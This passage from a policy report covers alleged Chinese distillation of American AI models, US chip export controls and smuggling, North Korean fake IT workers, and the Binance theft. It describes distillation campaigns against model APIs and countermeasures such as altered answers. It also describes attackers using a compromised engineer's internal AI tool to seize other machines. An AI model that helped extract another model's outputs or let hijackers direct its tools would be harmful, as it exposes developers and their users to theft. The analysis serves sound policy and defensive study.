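They claim that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. The dates are consistent with this. Fable 5 was available before 12 June, when access to it became restricted according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, so Moonshot had at least 34 days between Fable's release and K3's. That is probably too little time to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but enough to use Fable's answers late in training. CyberScoop reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios did not explain how the government knew when he first made the accusation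 in July. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that month that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Whether copying drives Chinese progress

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. If DeepSeek had collected ten billion tokens, they would equal only 0.07% of the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3.

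Distillation is more important than that percentage implies, because a model needs far less data in post-training, when it learns to use what it already knows, for example to work through a problem or recover from a mistake. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples. At 1,000 tokens per answer, ten billion tokens would be ten million answers, more than six times as many. Even if engineers discarded nine answers in ten, the remaining million could replace two-thirds of that set.

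DeepSeek's own research shows how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. Its team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a difficult American maths competition. When the team instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it scored 47%. Distillation was cheaper and more effective. DeepSeek owned the stronger model in this experiment, but the technique would work in much the same way on another company's model.

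The answers are also cheap. Fortune gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens, so ten billion would cost $500,000, not counting the charge for the questions, and resellers charge less. DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading mainly because it leaves out hardware and earlier research. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but even at Fable's price, ten billion tokens would have added less than a tenth to the total.

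There are good reasons to doubt that copying is the core of these companies' work. They still have to pre-train their models and make thousands of chips work together, and distillation does neither. DeepSeek has also published algorithms that other developers study. The White House and Anthropic have both made weaker claims than the agencies. Kratsios wrote for the White House in April that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

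The importance of distillation probably differs a lot between companies. At 1,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek total 150 million tokens, which is modest even for post-training, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies or through accounts that Anthropic missed. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied most of the post-training data for a coding model. Training the same model with and without the American answers would be the cleanest test of how much they helped, but only the Chinese companies could run it, and they have little reason to publish the result. On the public evidence, distillation looks like a valuable shortcut in post-training, especially for companies short of advanced chips, but calling it "core" looks like an overstatement.

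### A breach of contract or a threat from the state

Washington treats distillation as a matter between governments. In April the State Department ordered a worldwide diplomatic effort to draw attention to it, according to a cable described in Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). But the six named companies are private and have an obvious commercial motive. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. If so, the companies aren't state actors, and under the usual legal rules China isn't responsible for their actions.

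Distillation can still harm national security even if Beijing did not order it. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and that Chinese companies can pass these models to the military and intelligence services. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to any capable Chinese model with weak safeguards, distilled or not.

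American law is poorly suited to stopping unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that existing export controls don't cover it when done at scale. Trade secret law may not help much either, since it's hard to call a model's answers secret when the developer sells them to the public. An essay in Just Security proposed sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. These would hurt a company that depends on American goods or investors, but would do little to a reseller that can reopen under another name.

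China's government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In July the commerce ministry responded to the accusation against Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

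The day after the advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on them (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also offered talks. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

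The state-run Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is partly fair, because the agencies described models and methods in detail but released no records that an outsider could check. The ministry's charge of double standards is weaker. American companies have distilled Chinese models, but they don't need false accounts to do so when the models are open-weight and the licence permits it. China has a better argument in the lawsuits that CyberScoop mentions, in which authors and artists accuse American developers of training on their work without permission. Those lawsuits make the developers less sympathetic victims, but they have no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies allege.

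The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters in June. A denial would be easy to make, but many lawyers would advise silence whether or not the accusation was true.

### What bans and altered answers achieve

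The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers.

Banning accounts has not stopped the campaigns. Anthropic found that new accounts replace the ones it closes and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic announced better detection in February, and the Alibaba campaign, the largest known against the company, began two months later. Bans presumably make distillation slower and more expensive, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

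A developer can alter its model's answers to make a successful campaign less useful. It might shorten the reasoning, use a different but correct method or vary the style, without telling the customer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues tested a related idea on small models in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). They chose the teacher model's words so that a student model would learn less from them, and the student became worse at maths. Strengthening the effect also made the teacher less accurate. Developers have not published comparable results for a frontier model facing a real campaign. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

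Some honest customers would also get worse answers. Suppose a service has one million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the accounts receiving worse answers would be honest. With ten million honest accounts, the share would be more than four fifths. Heavy users, such as large companies and people running benchmarks, are the most likely to look suspicious. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers when they change answers, but developers can do this only if they can identify the researchers.

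Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that developers face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use. Distillers most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on those accounts, which makes it harder for students and small companies to get access.

Sharing information is probably the most promising of the three defences, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one. The White House has said it will share what it knows and help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. SecureWorld noted that the advisory leaves open who would organise the exchange between competitors and what legal protection the companies would have.

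Even good coordination would leave a gap, because a Chinese company can buy conversations that other people have already had with an American model. Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is harder to stop than direct questioning. The people who had the conversations may be ordinary users who don't know that anyone will train on the answers, so their accounts would show no unusual activity.

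## Restricted chips and the ways around export controls

Even a Chinese company that distils American models needs chips to train and run its own. The United States tries to limit the supply with licence requirements known as export controls. Chinese companies have still obtained restricted computing power by using smugglers, ordering chips in other countries through shell companies, and renting chips in foreign data centres.

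### Why chips are a control point

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Their fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. All of these companies rely to some degree on American technology, and on that basis the United States requires licences even for some chips that never enter the country.

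The number of chips matters as much as their quality. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days and 1,000 of them almost 40 years. A developer at the frontier therefore has to obtain tens of thousands of chips and put them in buildings with fast links, power and cooling, which is much harder to hide than a stolen file.

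### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, Washington mostly restricted particular buyers, such as military organisations and companies on its blacklists. Other Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and some could pass them on to restricted buyers. The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted the chips themselves for all buyers in China, along with the equipment for making them. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips.

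Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could legally sell in China for most of 2023.

The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on the speed of links between chips. It relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area.

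According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also covered companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could no longer order restricted chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence.

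Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay just under the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (rounded) | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
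| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Not eligible for those licences |

A buyer in a country that was neither a close ally nor an adversary could still import chips and send them to China. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. The rule's stated aim, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying anyone willing to accept security conditions.

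The diffusion rule also controlled the export of certain model weights, because a customer can train a model on rented chips and then export the model without moving the chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised companies that rent out computing power to ask whether a customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if one was required.

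Industry and allied governments protested the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The replacement took a year and a half, during which exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. The Commerce Department did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

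In September 2025 the department tried again to stop companies from using subsidiaries to get around the controls, extending its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed ones (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025)). About six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, in a deal under which China suspended its own new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025)). China can evidently do harm with its own controls, and Washington was willing to suspend a control to avoid that harm.

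### Permission to sell, and the rule on remote access

The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would also allow the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January lets officials approve such sales case by case. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders. If Nvidia supplied 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 100,000 to China, enough for the large training run described above.

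The January rule is also meant to track who uses the chips. Applicants must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other countries, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves, according to the Federal Register.

These measures did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A company that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could rent thousands in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions in this way.

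Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese-owned company based elsewhere counts as Chinese. The requirement also applies when a data centre changes customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

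The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 760 H100s would need about five months for the same run. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for useful research, but far too little to train a frontier model. It could spread its work over several data centres, but the rule counts linked data centres together, and unlinked ones are poorly suited to a single training run.

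The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might send them on. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. While tightening controls on chips, the rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the only US export classification written for the weights of trained models.

### What Congress put in the defence bill

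Presidents can quickly reverse rules like these, as happened with the H20, so some members of Congress want to write them into law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text of the annual defence bill released on 8 December contained three chip measures. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The Senate's July version would also require the department to certify to Congress, before approving sales of weaker chips, that the sales would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised people use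 the chips remotely (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms that detect smuggling, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. In one possible mechanism, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. This could expose a chip that has left its registered data centre, but not one that remains there while a Chinese customer uses it over the internet.

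The third measure, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said lawmakers had softened it but that it would still cover several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to export.

### Smuggling, shell buyers and rented chips

Smugglers usually buy chips already installed in servers and ship them under false descriptions, often through a third country. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that other suspects in the same investigation replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

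A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. Prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the defendants helped send many of them to China, setting out dummy machines to fool inspectors.

A shell buyer is a company that exists mainly to hide the real customer. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors said the defendants had used a firm registered as an estate agency, which sold no property, to send 400 A100 chips to China. Shell buyers can also order chips directly from the factory. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had used shell buyers to get TSMC to make more than two million of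 the main components of its Ascend processors. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for chip designers without official approval to place such orders.

Private profit seems to be the motive in most of these cases. Chinese buyers pay well for restricted chips, so smugglers have a reason to supply them even without instructions from Beijing.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At about $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion, more than 25 times the value in the Texas case. The range runs from hardly enough chips for one frontier developer to enough for several, so a policy that depends on the exact figure has little evidence behind it.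 Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small batches for different buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large training run than the total implies.

Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China.

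Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted chips, and that the smuggling happened after the chips had changed hands several times. Asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, he said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled any but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's shipment inspections, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Chips often sit boxed in a data centre for weeks or months before anyone installs them, which limits what inspectors can check.

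Renting chips abroad avoids having to ship them into China, and it was mostly legal before the November rule. The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Commerce Department now suggests that some earlier rental arrangements broke the law, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "contestable". Large companies can also afford to rent. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $155 million for 90 days.

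### What Russia, Iran and North Korea want chips for

China needs chips in the large quantities required for frontier AI models because its companies build them. Russia, Iran and North Korea don't build such models, and the best evidence of their demand for American chips comes from the wreckage of weapons.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year. At eight chips per server, that is almost 8,900, which could support a serious research programme but is small by Chinese or American standards. Russia's weapons need far less computing power. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that fits in one hand, in a Russian drone that could look for targets without an operator.

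The evidence on Iran concerns ordinary electronics more than AI chips. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found in 2022 that American companies had made 82% of the components it identified. In December 2024 American prosecutors charged two men with conspiring to send American electronics to Iran. One of the men ran a company that made navigation systems for the Revolutionary Guard's drones. There is little public evidence that Iran imports data-centre chips in large numbers.

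North Korea's purchases look similar. Conflict Armament Research found more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that struck Kharkiv in January 2024, and traced about three quarters of them to American companies. Many had been made within the previous three years, so North Korea had acquired them recently.

Rules based on total processing performance (TPP) and data centres do almost nothing to keep parts out of missiles and drones, which need only a handful of cheap ones. Distributors sell such parts by the million for cars and washing machines, so requiring a licence for each sale would be unworkable. Investigators have to trace recovered parts back to the traders who supplied them, which is slow and usually happens after the weapon has been fired. Chip controls are likely to raise prices and cause delays for these three states, but unlikely to cut off their supply.

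### Whether the controls slow China down

The strong models that Chinese companies have built under the controls do not prove that the controls fail. Moonshot said that the performance of Kimi K3 approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), but the company relied on chips overseas. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to those chips entirely.

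Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but did not. One person said this was partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and that the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The sources are anonymous, and a company behind schedule may blame American rules for delays that have other causes. Still, if Moonshot does expect to take twice as long without rented chips, K3 is stronger evidence of a large gap in the earlier controls than it is evidence that chips don't matter.

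Critics answer that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and some sales figures support them. According to IDC data that Reuters reported in 2026, Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the roughly four million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, or 41%. Huawei alone supplied about 812,000. Nvidia had about 55% of the market, compared with the 95% that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it once had.

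Card counts overstate the Chinese companies' position, however, because their chips are weaker. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. He favours strict controls, and his figures for 2026 were a forecast. But they show how China's chip industry can take over more of its home market while falling further behind the American one. Huawei can design better chips, but it struggles to make enough of them without the best manufacturing equipment. The MATCH Act could therefore matter more in the long run than another limit on Nvidia.

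It is also hard to say how much of the Chinese growth the controls caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules. In 2025, after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that turns down permitted American chips to help its own manufacturers would probably have supported them without export controls too. It is also unlikely to let its companies stay dependent on Nvidia.

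Lost sales are a more solid objection. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, some of which would have paid for research. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that the chip measures would harm American industry and should stay out of the defence bill. Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though a one-month drop could have other causes. In July, China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China had already shown with its rare-earth controls that it can disrupt those chains too.

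Scarcity also encourages Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. Z.AI says GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, matches models about three to four times its size. Such efficiency gains offset part of the shortage, but once the methods are published, American developers can often use them too, on many more chips.

The controls probably slow Chinese developers by months rather than years, and they probably also make China self-sufficient in chips sooner. Supporters who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will think this tradeoff is worthwhile. It looks much worse to anyone who expects a long competition, especially if allies keep selling China the equipment it needs to catch up.

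## North Korean workers hired under false identities

North Korea buys few advanced chips, but it places IT workers inside American technology companies under false identities, and their jobs give them legitimate access. To recruit an existing employee, a spy service has to pay, persuade or threaten someone the company already trusts, while a false applicant only has to get past the company's identity checks. Better checks therefore help against the North Korean scheme, but they would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who worked at Google under his own name.

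### How the scheme works

The worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. A real American's identity works best because its records are genuine. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, stole Americans' identities and sold them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. He received a five-year prison sentence.

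The worker then applies for remote jobs and interviews online. The FBI (2025) warned that contract work is a common way in. This is probably because the company that grants the access often hasn't done the hiring. Erick Prince, a New Yorker, used his firm to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false names.

Once hired, the worker must appear to be in the United States. The employer ships a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A paid helper receives it, connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. Matthew Knoot ran one in Nashville, where the laptops arrived addressed to "Andrew M.", a man whose identity the group had stolen. Knoot installed remote-control software, and a North Korean in China did the work, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals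 Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Other helpers attach a small device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The device is harder to detect because the laptop needs no extra software.

The wages go abroad, often through shell companies. A worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, but the regime confiscates most of it, according to Fortune. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), prepared with help from ten allied countries, warns that workers send their salaries to the North Korean agencies that employ them.

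Some workers also steal from their employers. Some workers whose employers discovered them have held code and data for ransom and sometimes published the code, according to FBI warnings quoted in WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). In June 2025 prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies, HR Dive reported.

The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by CoinGeek, found North Korean workers using AI to write résumés, alter their faces in video interviews, translate messages and write code once hired. A worker with poor English can now pass for a fluent speaker, and one person can probably hold more jobs at once. Gerut (2025) reports that CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in twelve months, up 220%, and attributed the increase to automation. Part of the rise may come from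 better detection. The scheme began years before these tools worked well, but AI has made it larger and cheaper to run.

### The prosecutions

The table gives the main recent American cases. In the largest, Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona and charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025). In the newest, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in October 2026. It also announced searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, but did not tell reporters whether the searches were connected to the charges.

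| Defendants | American companies | Workers or identities | Revenue or wages | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | 68 stolen identities | $17 million | 8½ years |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | At least 80 stolen identities | $5 million | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena and others | About 70 | 14 people charged, including helpers | $3 million | None yet |
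| Erick Prince and others | More than 64 | At least 3 workers | $943,000 | 18 months (Prince) |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | 1 stolen identity | $250,000 | 18 months |

The averages run from about $15,000 to $63,000 per company. That is less than a year's pay for most American software engineers, so many of the jobs probably lasted only a few months. Employers' other losses can be larger than the wages. In Knoot's case, the companies spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid the worker.

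These five cases add up to about $26 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Fortune reported an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless earnings rose steeply or the Treasury counted workers in more countries. On either estimate, prosecutors have reached only a small part of the scheme. They mostly catch the American helpers, and eight of the Wangs' co-defendants remain at large.

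### How far it has reached AI companies

There is little public evidence that these workers have infiltrated AI developers. The clearest case with a link to AI is that of the Wangs. Between January and April 2024, one of their overseas partners gained access to a laptop and files belonging to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The stolen material included technical data covered by American arms export rules. The department did not say that it included model weights or training methods, or describe the contractor as a developer of frontier models.

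Google has said that North Koreans applied for its jobs, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), though this is much weaker evidence than a hire would be. Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had met had accidentally hired a North Korean IT worker. This suggests that even large companies with professional recruiters are vulnerable, but it is based on the officials' impressions from meetings rather than a count of cases.

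North Korean hackers have also targeted people seeking AI jobs. Researchers found fake application sites impersonating companies that included Anthropic, according to an NBC News investigation republished in Gear News Mag's *'We've got a live one.'* (2026). The hackers aimed to infect honest applicants' computers, which they could exploit once an applicant was hired. The head of a team that found one such site told CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, that he knew of no victims yet.

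Frontier developers may be harder for North Korean workers to get hired at than many technology companies, because they often expect staff in the office for part of the week. The developers' suppliers could be easier to get into. A contractor who labels training data or maintains software from home may never meet anyone from the developer but still have a password to one of its systems.

### Cryptocurrency theft and the Binance attack

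North Korea earns far more by stealing cryptocurrency than from its workers' wages. American intelligence agencies think it stole roughly $2 billion in 2025, including about $1.4 billion from one exchange, Bybit. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites figures from the analysis company Chainalysis that put suspected North Korean thefts from 2021 to 2026 at more than $13 billion. Nearly half came from one attack on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

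The methods hackers used against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, would also work against an AI developer. In June, an engineer on the team that maintains the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords. By then the hackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

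In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and this time they posed as an employer. After interviews with the fake company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines.

Nine days later the hackers ran a script that emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reported that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

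The FBI said North Korea "was responsible" for the theft and named a hacking group it calls TraderTraitor, as quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it. Outsiders can trace the stolen funds using a list of addresses the FBI published, but that doesn't prove who took them. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers. If so, later transfers are evidence about the launderers more than the thieves.

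People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts much worse soon. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model."

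Segal's account fits the known facts better. Fake recruiters and infected downloads are old methods, and Zhao has a reason to prefer an explanation that makes the breach look hard to prevent. The analysis company Elliptic said that the laundering, which sent funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation under human supervision. Still, victims rarely learn how an attacker wrote a message or a program. Landymore (2026) noted in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* that it is unclear whether AI produced the personal photos and videos that the fake recruiter used to win the engineer's trust.

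The hijacked tool should worry AI developers most, because they rely heavily on AI tools that can read code and run commands for their users. Anyone who takes over a user's computer can use these tools too. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for what AI agents may do third among AI security priorities.

### What North Korea wants from the access

Money is the best-supported motive. Okta, a company that sells login software, concluded that the scheme mainly raises funds, and described espionage and extortion as outliers. It also concluded that the scheme's targets seem to depend on which remote jobs are available. Barnhart said in an interview quoted in The Week's *North Korea's army of fake IT workers* that workers have earnings quotas.

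The pattern of applications also suggests that the workers are looking for well-paid jobs, and that access to an AI developer would be a side effect. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 interviews at over 5,000 companies. At about 1.3 interviews per company, the workers seem to be applying wherever they can. A spy service that wanted one laboratory's secrets would presumably keep trying the same few employers. Okta has not explained how it gathered the data, and it acknowledges that the sample covers only a small part of the scheme.

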